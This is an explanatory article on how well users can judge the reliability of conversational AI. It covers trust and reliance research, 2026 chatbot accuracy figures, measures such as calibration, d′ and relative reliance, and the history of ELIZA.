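# How well users can judge when a conversational AI system is reliable

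## What it means for a chatbot to be reliable, and for a user to know it

A chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language. People now ask chatbots many of the questions they once took to a search engine, a reference book or a knowledgeable friend. Some of the answers are false, so users have to decide which to believe. Psychologists, engineers and computer scientists study how well users make that decision.

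A user might ask an AI system when the singer Bob Marley died and when his home in Kingston became a museum. The system answers 1981 and 1987, both in the same plain, confident prose. The first answer is right, but the second is wrong. The museum opened on 11 May 1986, the fifth anniversary of Marley's death, and Jamaica's *Daily Gleaner* reported the opening the next day. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, records 1987 as the actual reply of AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries that Google places at the top of its search results.

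### Reliability, human-likeness, trust and reliance

A chatbot's reliability is how often its answers are correct, either overall or on a given kind of question. A reliability figure means little unless the reader knows which questions it covers, since the same chatbot may do well on dates of death and poorly on museum openings.

Human-likeness is how closely a system's conversation resembles a person's, and it is separate from reliability. A pocket calculator is very reliable but doesn't talk like a person, and the museum answer would have sounded just as human if it had given the right year. People easily confuse the two because a person who talks fluently and aptly about a subject usually knows something about it.

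Trust is a user's belief that the system's answers are dependable, and reliance is the act of adopting those answers, repeating them or acting on them. Engineers drew this distinction well before current chatbots existed. In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See reviewed research on autopilots, industrial controllers and similar equipment, and defined trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual has something to lose. They treated reliance as a behaviour that depends on more than trust. An operator may trust the automation but have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Similarly, a chatbot user in a hurry may paste in an answer they half doubt, and a user who believes an answer may look it up anyway because an employer insists.

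Lee and See wanted people to rely on automation appropriately, not simply more. They described two ways reliance goes wrong. Misuse is relying on automation when one shouldn't, as when the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Disuse is rejecting automation that would help, as some paper-mill operators did with automated controllers. Lee and See's remedy is trust that matches what the automation can do, and they distinguished several aspects of this match. Calibration is how closely a person's level of trust corresponds to the automation's capability. Resolution is how finely trust varies as capability varies, so a person who trusts an excellent system and a mediocre one almost equally has poor resolution. Specificity is the degree to which trust attaches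 to one function or moment instead of the whole machine.

For chatbots, the corresponding errors are overreliance, which means adopting a wrong answer, and underreliance, which means rejecting a right one. Printing a chatbot's incorrect date of 1987 in a travel guide is overreliance. An example of underreliance is a user who refuses to believe that Marley died in 1981 because they have heard that chatbots make things up. Underreliance gets less attention, probably because ignored correct answers rarely make the news.

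### Judging the system and judging the answer

Judging how often a chatbot is right is different from judging whether a particular answer is right, and a user can do one well and the other badly. At the request of The New York Times, the AI start-up Oumi analysed 4,326 Google searches and found AI Overviews accurate 91% of the time in February 2026. A user who knew that figure exactly and received 100 answers, nine of them false, would know to expect about nine errors but not which answers were wrong. Accepting every answer would mean accepting all nine errors. Rejecting nine at random would be worse, because on average about eight of the rejected answers would be right and fewer than one would be wrong.

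This user's trust is perfectly calibrated to the system, but the user has no discrimination, which is the ability to tell the system's right answers from its wrong ones. Conversely, a historian of Kingston who believes that chatbots are wrong half the time badly misjudges the system, but would still immediately notice that the museum date is wrong.

Knowing a chatbot's average accuracy can help a user choose between chatbots or decide how much time to set aside for checking, but it can't tell the user whether a particular answer is correct. Lee and See's idea of specificity comes closest to what the user needs. They wrote of trust that follows "moment-to-moment fluctuations in automation capability", and of adjustments that a person should make when the situation changes. But a chatbot's accuracy can vary from one answer to the next without any change that the user can see. AI Overviews may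 generate a new response each time, as The Star notes, so a user who enters the same query twice within seconds can get an accurate answer and then an inaccurate one.

### How a large language model produces an answer

Current chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), which developers train on large amounts of text to produce language. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a very large set of adjustable numbers. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that might come next. During training, software repeatedly compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts the numbers slightly to make that token more probable. To write, the program picks a next token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and computes again.

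A model at this stage continues any text it receives. Developers then train it further on sample conversations, ratings of its answers, and problems whose solutions a computer can check, until it answers questions as users expect. Many current models write out long intermediate steps before they answer, and many can search the web.

The model doesn't have to look facts up in a list of verified facts during this procedure. What it has learned about the Marley museum is spread through the same numbers that encode its grammar, and it produces "1987" by the same kind of steps as it would produce "1986". The randomness in picking tokens also helps explain why the same question can get different answers.

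Web search makes chatbots more accurate, but it also introduces errors. In Google's own tests, Gemini 3, the model behind AI Overviews, gave incorrect information 28% of the time when used on its own. The company says AI Overviews is more accurate because it draws on search results first. In *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (Stanford HAI, 2026), Mirac Suzgun and James Zou describe an audit of six chatbots on same-day news, in which they sorted all 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 38.8% of them, the chatbot had failed to find relevant material. In another 32.7%, it had answered from a source that covered the same topic but gave different facts. For instance, the BBC's Hindi service had reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant mariners, but one chatbot found an English-language industry site that put the share at 10–12% and answered 10%.

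When the chatbots in that audit retrieved a correct source, they almost always extracted the right answer. In one exception, AI Overviews was asked what year the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame. It linked to the organisation's website, which lists Ma as an inductee, but responded that there was no record of his induction.

### How often chatbots were wrong in late 2026

The best models can solve problems that almost no one can, but they still get simple facts wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions built to be hard for AI, leading models gained 30 percentage points in a single year, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

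*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating, Cameron and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that measures this fairly directly. It tests recall of facts in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and a model loses points for a wrong answer but none for declining to answer. In *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis launched in October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% of questions right and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so the model gave false answers to about 12% of the questions and declined or only partly answered the remaining 9% or so. Of the questions it answered outright, it got roughly one in eight wrong.

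Two of Google's Gemini 4 models have the lowest "hallucination rate" on the same benchmark, 4%. The name is a little misleading, because the rate is the share of false answers among only the questions that a model did *not* get right. It reflects how readily the model declines when it lacks the answer, and is a poor measure of how much the model knows. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the next-lowest rate, 8%.

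A newer model does not always give fewer false answers. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1 in September, it answered more questions correctly than Claude Fable 5 (67.2% against 65.4%). But on the questions it did not get right, it gave a wrong answer rather than abstaining 72.6% of the time, up from 63.6%. As a result, it gave about 24 false answers per hundred questions, up from 22. Anthropic reported the same pattern for Mythos 5.1, which abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. About three months later, Fable 5.2 gave only about 12 false answers per hundred questions, even though Artificial Analysis had by then removed the questions that had become too easy.

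Most users ask easier questions than this benchmark does, and they use products that can search. One estimate for that setting is the 91% figure for AI Overviews, up from 85% in October 2025. Google objects that the test questions contained errors and do not resemble what people search for, and Oumi checked the answers with AI, which can also err. In the Stanford audit, the best chatbot got 95.6% of the news questions right. The audit dates from February 2026, and companies have since replaced the models it tested. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), the underlying paper, explains that the questions were multiple choice with five options, and that accuracy fell by 16–17% when the researchers removed the options.

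Chatbots seem to be less reliable on practical questions about rules and deadlines. McQue's NPR story *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) covers a study of seven chatbots before the American midterm elections. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics in October were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude was wrong or out of date one time in three and ChatGPT one time in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. If the figures are even roughly right, the family of models that leads on factual recall was among the worst on voting procedure, so a chatbot's general ranking would have been a poor guide for users with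 voting questions.

Fact checkers at the British charity Full Fact found a similar unevenness when they put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, they report that the chatbots gave accurate answers to many of the 22 questions they analysed, but also presented old figures as current and rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied to all of it.

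### Why a calculator or an expert is easier to judge

Judging whether a calculator is reliable is nearly the same as judging whether one of its answers is correct. It runs one fixed procedure, so a user who checks a few sums by hand can trust the rest, and it usually shows an error message when a request is outside its range. Lee and See named three kinds of information on which people base their trust in a machine: its performance, the process by which it works, and the purpose for which its designers built it. A calculator's owner understands all three fairly well. A chatbot's user sees many answers but often never learns which were correct, cannot follow the process, and learns little from the purpose because the designers intended the chatbot for almost any question.

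People judge human experts by other means. Lee and See give the example of engineers, whom people trust because of the education and regulation behind the role, regardless of what they know about the individual. An expert who can do the hard parts of a subject can also generally do the easy parts, so a client can infer one from the other. That inference is unsafe with a chatbot, which can make errors because of things that would hardly trouble a person. The six chatbots in the Stanford audit averaged 79.3% on questions from the BBC's Hindi service and between 88.9% and 91.3% on those from the other five services, although the models read Hindi fluently. Suzgun and Zou also changed one small detail in some of the questions so that each rested on a false premise. Four leading models scored between 19% and 70% on these questions, compared with between 88% and 96% on ordinary ones. A user who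 misremembers a name may well not realize that their question rests on a false premise.

Chatbot users can check an answer in ways that the pilots and plant operators in the older research often could not. Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, points out that those studies typically had a person accept or override a single recommendation, often with no way to verify it at the time. Someone talking to a chatbot can rephrase the question, generate the answer again, ask for the reasoning or look the matter up elsewhere. How much this helps depends on what the user finds. Oumi judged that 56% of the *correct* AI Overviews in February linked to pages that did not fully support them. The museum date came with three links: a Facebook page that did not mention when the museum opened, a travel blog that was inexact about it, and a Wikipedia article that gave both 1986 and 1987.

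## How a user's judgement is measured

The two simplest ways to study how well people judge a chatbot are to ask how much they trust it and to count how often they follow its answers. Researchers have done a lot of both, but a person can trust a chatbot and often follow its answers without knowing which ones are wrong.

### Trust ratings and agreement rates

Trust questionnaires ask people to rate statements about a system, usually on a scale of one to five or one to seven. The ratings predict behaviour only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who said they relied on the system more did follow its advice more often, but the correlation was 0.425, so the ratings accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice. Pyae surveyed 153 frequent chatbot users and found no detectable correlation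 (0.01) between agreeing that "I generally trust the chatbot's answers" and agreeing that one double-checks before acting. Each was measured with a single question, and such crude measures tend to hide real relationships, so a weak link may still exist. Even so, trust scores seem to be a poor guide to how carefully someone uses a chatbot.

An agreement rate is the share of decisions in which a person's final answer matches the AI's. Eight of the 22 reliance experiments reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reported this rate. It improves on measures of opinion by recording behaviour, but it doesn't account for whether the AI was right. A high agreement rate alone therefore doesn't show poor judgement, because the person may have been following good advice.

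Following even mediocre advice can be sensible. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had people answer difficult multiple-choice questions with help from one of two older language models. Participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time, although the models got only about half of these questions right. Despite this apparent overreliance, participants would have done slightly better by agreeing every time. Few knew the subjects, and when they rejected the model's answer, their own was right 33% of the time, while the model's was right 39% of the time.

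*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) distinguishes two standards that researchers often confuse. Outcome-graded reliance is judged by whether the advice was right, while strategy-graded reliance is judged by whether following the advice was a good policy, given what the person could have known. For example, a system that is right 91% of the time might wrongly give 1987 as the year a museum in Kingston opened. A user who knows nothing about Kingston and accepts that answer has made an error by outcome but arguably not by strategy.

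### Confidence: calibration error and discrimination

Steyvers and colleagues also asked participants to estimate the probability that each answer was correct. A researcher who has these estimates and knows which answers were correct can compute calibration and discrimination separately.

Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The researcher sorts the answers into bands by stated confidence, say 60–80% and 80–100%, and compares the average confidence in each band with the share of its answers that were right. Bands with more answers count for more:

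calibration error = sum over all bands of (answers in the band ÷ all answers) × |average confidence − share right|

Suppose a user judges 100 answers. The user is 95% confident in 60 of them and 70% confident in the other 40. Of the first group, 51 (85%) are right, and of the second, 29 (72.5%) are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 10 and 2.5 percentage points, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2.5 = 7 points.

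Discrimination is the chance that a right answer gets more confidence than a wrong one. The researcher pairs every right answer with every wrong answer and counts the pairs in which the right one got the higher confidence, with ties usually counting as half:

discrimination = pairs in which the right answer got more confidence ÷ (right answers × wrong answers)

Statisticians call this number the AUC, for "area under the curve", because it can also be calculated as the area under a graph. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The user in the example scores 0.59 across 80 × 20 = 1,600 pairs, which is not much better than guessing, although their calibration error is only 7 points. A user who gave all 100 answers a confidence of 80% would have a calibration error of zero and an AUC of 0.5. Steyvers and colleagues found AUCs of about 0.6 for people reading the models' ordinary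 explanations.

Calibration and discrimination can also diverge in language models. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that the two correlate only weakly across many of the confidence scores that researchers extract from these models. In the paper's example, a model with mediocre discrimination would have to withhold more than half of its correct answers to reduce its error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful ones. A user who tries to believe only the safest answers faces the same tradeoff between avoiding errors and rejecting correct answers.

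Calibration error doesn't show whether a user was too confident or not confident enough. Calculating it for one person also takes many judgements, and each participant in the Steyvers experiments judged only 40 answers, so the researchers calculated it for whole groups. In a group figure, one person's overconfidence can cancel another's underconfidence.

### Accepting and rejecting: d′

People using a chatbot rarely put a probability on an answer; they just decide whether to use it. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that describes how people pick out a signal from noise, can measure discrimination from these choices alone. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) applies it to tests in which job candidates have to check an AI's work.

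The theory assumes that each answer strikes the user as more or less sound. Right answers seem sounder on average, but the two kinds overlap, because some wrong answers sound excellent and some right ones sound odd. The user accepts every answer that seems sounder than some threshold. The measure of discrimination, d′ (pronounced "d prime"), is the distance between the average right answer and the average wrong answer on this scale of apparent soundness, in units of the spread. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which uses the theory to study when language models take action, gives the standard formulas. For a user judging answers they become:

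d′ = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

c = −½ × [z(share of right answers accepted) + z(share of wrong answers accepted)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve: z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A user who accepts 84% of right answers and 16% of wrong ones has a d′ of about 2, while one who accepts 84% of both has a d′ of 0. The criterion c gives the position of the user's threshold for accepting an answer, and is negative for a lenient user and positive for a strict one. Because z is infinite at 0% and 100%, researchers adjust the counts slightly when someone accepts all or none of the answers. If the bell-curve assumptions hold, d′ can be converted into an AUC, and a d′ of 1 corresponds to about 0.76.

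Overreliance can therefore arise in two ways. A user may be unable to tell right answers from wrong ones, or may tell them apart fairly well but still accept nearly all of them. A single score for "appropriate reliance" does not separate the two. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that adding explanations to an AI's advice raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the system presented the advice. But participants did not get better at overriding wrong advice, which they did 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. The effect of explanations on how often people followed advice did not detectably differ between right and wrong advice. The paper warns against reading the gain as better discrimination. When most of the advice is right, anything that makes people follow it more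 often will tend to raise such a score.

### How a better judge can get a lower score

In a hypothetical example, two people each ask a chatbot 100 questions, and it answers 80 correctly and 20 incorrectly. When either person rejects an answer, they answer the question themselves and get it right half the time.

User A is trusting and accepts 95% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones, which comes to 76 right answers and 16 wrong ones. User A rejects the other 8 answers and gets half of those questions right, for a final score of 76 + 4 = 80. User B is more discerning and accepts 75% of the right answers and 25% of the wrong ones, which comes to 60 right answers and 5 wrong ones. User B rejects the other 35 answers and also gets half of those questions right, for a final score of 60 + 17.5 = 77.5.

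| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 95% | 75% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 80% | 25% |
| d′ | 0.80 | 1.35 |
| Final score, 80 right and 20 wrong | 80 | 77.5 |
| Final score, 50 right and 50 wrong | 53.75 | 62.5 |

User B is a much better judge than User A but ends up with fewer right answers because they are too strict. When 80 of the system's 100 answers are right, an answer has to look quite bad before a user gains by replacing it with their own answer, which has a 50% chance of being right. If User B kept the same d′ but accepted 95% of the right answers, they would also accept about 62% of the wrong ones and end up with about 82 right answers, more than User A.

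Now suppose the chatbot gives 50 right and 50 wrong answers, and both users accept the same shares of each as before. User A scores 47.5 + 6.25 = 53.75 and User B scores 37.5 + 25 = 62.5, so the better judge now scores higher. This happens whenever the chatbot is right less than about 65% of the time.

User A's score of 80 is also what someone would get by accepting every answer from the AI. Peh and colleagues call the success rate of the lowest-effort strategy, such as submitting the AI's own output, the "AI floor" of a test question. In their model, the information that a question gives about a person is multiplied by 1 − floor ÷ P, where P is the person's chance of success, so the question gives almost no information when P is barely above the floor. Yet 16 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed reported the accuracy of final decisions, which combines the user's judgement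 with the system's.

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, worked out how loose the connection between accuracy and judgement can be. They considered yes-or-no questions, where rejecting the AI's answer means choosing the opposite one. If a system is right 70% of the time and a user accepts 70% of its answers, the final accuracy can be anywhere from 40% to 100%. A user with no discrimination gets, on average:

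final accuracy = a × p + (1 − a) × (1 − p)

where a is the share of answers accepted and p is the system's accuracy. Here that comes to 58%, and as long as the system beats chance, such a user can never expect to do better than the system alone.

The same researchers describe two hypothetical decision aids that each raise final accuracy from 50% to 60% with this system. With one aid, users accept only 30% of the answers, but every answer they accept is right. With the other, users accept 90% of the answers, including every wrong one, and the 10% they reject are all right. If an experiment reported only accuracy, the two aids would look equally good.

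Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, offer a way to say how much each kind of failing costs. They compare three scores: the best that anyone could achieve by choosing between the AI's answer and the person's own; the best that anyone could achieve while following the AI exactly as often as the participant did; and what the participant achieved. Then:

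loss from relying too much or too little = best score − best score at the participant's rate of reliance

loss from poor discrimination = best score at the participant's rate of reliance − actual score

Guo and colleagues divide both by the largest gain that combining the two sources of answers could bring, so that results from different experiments are comparable. They applied this to an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from a law-school admission test with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. Participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. The benchmark is demanding because it assumes someone who makes perfect use of all the available information, but Guo and colleagues say a more conservative version led to the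 same conclusions.

### What the user would have answered alone

Suppose a user accepts a right answer about the Marley museum. They may have judged the chatbot well, or they may simply have known the date. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, argue that researchers need to separate these cases, and they do so by asking for an answer twice, once before the participant sees the AI's advice and once after. They then set aside every case in which the advice merely agreed with the first answer, and calculate two rates from the rest:

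relative AI reliance = times the user switched to right advice ÷ times the user began with a wrong answer and got right advice

relative self-reliance = times the user kept a right answer ÷ times the user began with a right answer and got wrong advice

A perfect judge would score 100% on both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues measured both rates in about 200 people, who had to say whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants who saw only the AI's verdict scored 30% on relative AI reliance and 72% on relative self-reliance.

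Participants switched to the AI's answer 30% of the time when it was right and 28% of the time when it was wrong, which gives a d′ of about 0.04, or practically no discrimination. The researchers took the 72% of cases in which participants didn't switch to a wrong answer as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But the two switching rates suggest that participants mostly kept their first answer whether the advice was right or wrong. Their accuracy fell from 55.5% to 53.9% after the advice. When the system also highlighted the words behind its verdict, the switching rates were 39% and 31%, for a d′ of about 0.2.

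It is easy to improve either rate by making the other worse, so a researcher who reports only one can make almost any design look good. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples produced higher relative AI reliance than explanations that listed features of the case, but lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. The margins of error were wide, but this is the pattern we would expect if examples made advice more persuasive whether or not it was correct.

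Asking people for their own answer before they see the AI's has drawbacks. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that people may cling to their first answer, and that many real decisions do not include an independent first answer. For example, someone who asks a chatbot when a museum opened generally has no date in mind. Researchers also disagree on how to count the cases. Raees and Papangelis give the example of a person who starts out wrong, gets wrong advice and stays wrong. Under the traditional definition this is overreliance, but Schemmer and colleagues leave it out, because when the first answer, the advice and the final answer are all the same, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. Two studies can therefore report quite different amounts of overreliance from identical behaviour.

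### Experiments with mostly wrong advice

People often object that the advice in these experiments is unrealistically bad, and they are right about the facts. The software in the hotel-review experiment was right 86% of the time, but Schemmer and colleagues selected reviews so that participants saw it fail on half of them. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions from across the range of the models' confidence, so the models were right 50% to 63% of the time. Other researchers write the wrong answers themselves. By comparison, AI Overviews was right 91% of the time in Oumi's analysis.

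There is a good reason for doing it. The hotel-review participants each judged 16 reviews, and with a system that was right 91% of the time they would have seen only one or two wrong verdicts each. Nobody can estimate what share of wrong answers a person accepts from one or two cases. An even mix of right and wrong answers gives the most precise measure of d′ for a given number of questions. (Going all the way to advice that is always wrong defeats the purpose, because the experiment then never shows how often the person would have accepted a right answer.)

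In the worked example, a test with 50 right and 50 wrong answers correctly identifies User B as the better judge. That doesn't mean User B also gets more right answers in daily life, where the chatbot may be right 80% of the time or more. The test also overstates the harm in daily use. User A accepts 40 wrong answers per hundred answers in the test, but 16 when the chatbot is right 80% of the time and about 7 when it is right 91% of the time. A headline that people "believed 80% of the AI's false answers" may therefore be accurate but a poor guide to how many false things they believe after an ordinary week of use.

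Laboratory experiments may also understate how readily people accept an occasional error. The example holds each user's acceptance rates fixed, but real people probably adjust theirs. Schoeffer and colleagues cite experiments by Dunning and colleagues in which people relied too much on highly accurate systems and too little on poor ones. If people do adjust this way, those who have just watched a system fail half the time in an experiment will be warier than those whose chatbot has been right all week. Estimating everyday harm would require acceptance rates from normal use, how often the chatbot errs on the questions people really ask, and how serious each error is for them. The participants are also a limitation. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 experiments used lay people or crowd workers, and about 45% set tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise.

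### Signs of overreliance in interaction logs

All these measures depend on questions with known answers and clear choices. Much chatbot use is less clear-cut. A person planning a trip may exchange a dozen messages, paste in some sentences and rewrite others, and it is hard to tell afterwards when they accepted an error.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, looked for signs of overreliance in people's mouse and keyboard use. Their 77 participants, mostly young adults from two universities, used a GPT-4 chatbot for a quiz about survival situations, an article summary and a travel plan. The researchers planted plausible false information in the chatbot's replies and measured overreliance by how much of it influenced the participants' final work. A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, mouse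 movements, typing, copying, pasting, highlighting, deleting, pauses of three seconds or more and switches to other windows. Software then grouped similar sequences of actions.

Five patterns were related to overreliance. People who missed more of the false information copied and pasted often, skipped reading the task at the start and kept going back to the chatbot's replies. They also jumped to prominent places on the page instead of working through particular passages. Those who caught more of the errors read the task carefully first and edited text after pasting it. The fifth and most surprising pattern was that some people hesitated over a false reply and asked the chatbot about it, but then accepted it anyway. An observer might easily mistake such questions for critical thinking.

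Logs like these could allow software to detect overreliance as it happens, when a warning might still help. But the evidence so far is only correlational. Liu and colleagues also told participants to use the chatbot and set time limits that made it hard to finish without it, so hurried copying may partly reflect those conditions. A more basic problem is that a user who pastes in a correct paragraph without reading it leaves much the same record as one who pastes in a false one, and an expert who recognises a good answer at a glance may leave that record too.

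## ELIZA and the first users who credited a program with understanding

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), built ELIZA between 1964 and 1966, and many people consider it the first chatbot. Users typed to it on an electric typewriter connected to a distant computer, and it typed back. In its best-known form, ELIZA held no facts about dates or places, so it could not answer questions about them. Some users still believed that it understood them. That is a different mistake from believing a wrong answer, though writers still tell the story as a warning about trusting chatbots.

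### How ELIZA composed a reply

In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) separated the program from its script, a list of keywords with rules attached to each. His DOCTOR script made the program respond roughly like a Rogerian psychotherapist, who draws clients out by reflecting their statements back to them. The largest script he had tried contained about 50 keywords.

In the conversation that Weizenbaum published, the user at one point types "It's true. I am unhappy." The rules in Weizenbaum's printed script produce the reply as follows:

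1. The program reads from left to right and looks up each word in the list of keywords. "It's" and "true" are not on the list, so when the program reaches the full stop, it discards the first sentence.
2. "I" and "am" are both keywords. The program replaces them with "you" and "are", which turns the second sentence into "you are unhappy". Some keywords have a rank, and the highest-ranked keyword in a sentence determines which rules apply. These two have no rank, so the first one, "I", takes precedence.
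3. The program tries the decomposition rules listed under "I". A decomposition rule is a pattern that cuts a sentence into numbered parts. The first pattern requires "you want" or "you need", and fails. The second requires "you are" and, somewhere after it, "sad", "unhappy", "depressed" or "sick". This one fits, and "unhappy" becomes part 5.
4. The pattern comes with four reassembly rules, which are templates for a reply, and the program uses them in rotation. It has just used the first, "I am sorry to hear you are …", on the user's previous statement. It therefore takes the second and types "Do you think coming here will help you not to be unhappy".

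In Weizenbaum's notation, the two rules are:

(0 YOU ARE 0 (*SAD UNHAPPY DEPRESSED SICK) 0)

(DO YOU THINK COMING HERE WILL HELP YOU NOT TO BE 5)

Each 0 stands for any number of words, including none, and the 5 stands for the fifth part of the user's sentence. The pattern ignores the words that match a 0. If a user typed "I am never unhappy", the second 0 would match "never", and the program might well reply that it was sorry to hear the user was unhappy.

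When a statement contains no keyword, the program usually gives a stock reply, such as "Please go on" or "What does that suggest to you". Occasionally it brings up something the user said earlier. Near the end of the published conversation, the user types only "Bullies", and ELIZA asks whether this has anything to do with the fact that "your boyfriend made you come here". The user had mentioned the boyfriend near the start, so the question looks like an insight into her life.

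A simple counter can produce this effect. Whenever "my" is the highest-ranked keyword in a statement, the program stores a reworded copy of the statement. The program also counts from 1 to 4 over and over, and if the count is at 4 when a statement has no keyword, it prints the oldest stored copy. *Joseph Weizenbaum's Original ELIZA*, a web page about the original code, which Jeff Shrager and an MIT archivist found in 2021, describes this counter. *The Interpersonal ELIZA Effect* points out that the program stored only the user's sentences, not conclusions about the user.

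### Why the therapist's role hid the program's ignorance

Weizenbaum noticed that the psychiatric interview is one of the few conversations in which one party can "assume the pose of knowing almost nothing of the real world". If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the psychiatrist has a reason for asking, not that he has never heard of boats. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024) quotes a similar example that Weizenbaum later gave the writer Pamela McCorduck, in which a patient whose psychiatrist asks about San Francisco's fishing fleet doesn't wonder why such a smart man knows nothing about it.

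According to Weizenbaum, people who feel understood defend that impression by crediting their partner with background knowledge, insight and reasoning. An odd reply may improve their opinion of the partner, because they think up a clever reason for it. They abandon that impression only when these excuses become too numerous or contradict each other. If he was right, some replies that should have lowered a user's opinion of ELIZA may have raised it. Weizenbaum offered this as an account of how conversation works and reported no measurements.

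In *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967), Weizenbaum explained that people about to try DOCTOR were also told to imagine a problem suitable for a psychiatrist, pretend to be talking to one, and never leave that role. The replies quickly got worse if they did. These instructions make early users' reactions harder to interpret, because someone who confided in the program as if it understood may have believed that it did, or may have just been following the instructions.

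### Weizenbaum's argument about credibility

Weizenbaum was already thinking about how programs fool people before he created ELIZA. In a 1962 article about a program that played the board game gomoku, he suggested, somewhat sarcastically, a way to score the makers of "artificially intelligent" programs. The score, according to *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, was the percentage of observers fooled multiplied by the time they took to catch on.

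By 1966 Weizenbaum saw "a certain danger" in how easily a program like ELIZA could create an illusion of understanding, "hence perhaps of judgment deserving of credibility". People increasingly made important decisions in response to computer output, and whoever interpreted that output had to judge whether it was credible, much as ELIZA's users did.

The argument has two steps. The first is that a program can seem to understand when it doesn't, and ELIZA is good evidence for this. The second is that people who think a program understands them will also think its judgement is sound. This is plausible, because people who understand what we say often do give better advice. But it is a separate claim, and it may not always hold. A patient who feels completely understood by her therapist may still not ask him for tax advice. Weizenbaum was therefore right to qualify the claim with "perhaps".

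Weizenbaum proposed an experiment in which people would converse with ELIZA while believing that a person was typing in another room, and he would gradually make the program worse until they stopped believing it. He also asked what people would come to believe about ELIZA if they knew from the start that it was a machine, which is closer to the position of someone using a chatbot today. He reported that some people "have been very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human, and called this a striking form of Turing's test, in which a judge tries to tell a program from a person. He did not say how many people he meant, how many had tried the program, or what they were told beforehand.

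Weizenbaum never ran these experiments himself. A group of ELIZA researchers reports on its website, ELIZAGEN, that in March 2024 it found a signed outline for a companion paper in MIT's archives. The outline describes experiments on miscommunication and how people repair it. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* quotes its opening point, that one or both parties to a conversation can feel understood when the other has grasped only a fragment. Shrager takes the outline as evidence that Weizenbaum designed ELIZA as a research tool and that its fame as a chatbot was an accident.

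### The secretary who asked for privacy

The best-known ELIZA user is Weizenbaum's secretary, whose story he told in 1967. She had watched him work on the program for a long time and knew it was a machine. One day she asked to try it. After typing a few sentences while he watched, she asked him, "Would you mind leaving the room, please?" He took this as evidence that the program had succeeded in maintaining an illusion of understanding.

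Later accounts added to the story. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum retold it and concluded that brief contact with a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". *To chat or bot to chat*, an article on the ethics of mental health chatbots, describes his assistant as disclosing personal matters and forming a superficial relationship with ELIZA. The 1967 account includes neither detail and does not say what she typed.

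Berry and Ciston (2024) tried to identify the secretary. They searched lists of support staff and considered whether she might be fictional or a composite of several users. One person who had worked with Weizenbaum in the 1980s recalled that the secretary had once introduced them to ELIZA. In August 2024 Berry and Ciston added that they now believed they knew her name "with a high degree of certainty", but they did not publish it. She therefore probably existed, but the account of what happened comes only from Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA.

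Even if Weizenbaum remembered the incident perfectly, it does not establish his interpretation. Most people would rather not type about their private lives while their employer watches, whatever they think of the machine. People also want privacy when writing a diary, without believing that the diary understands them. Eisenmann, Mlynář and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Machine Down* that the privacy of talking to a machine may itself have been part of ELIZA's appeal.

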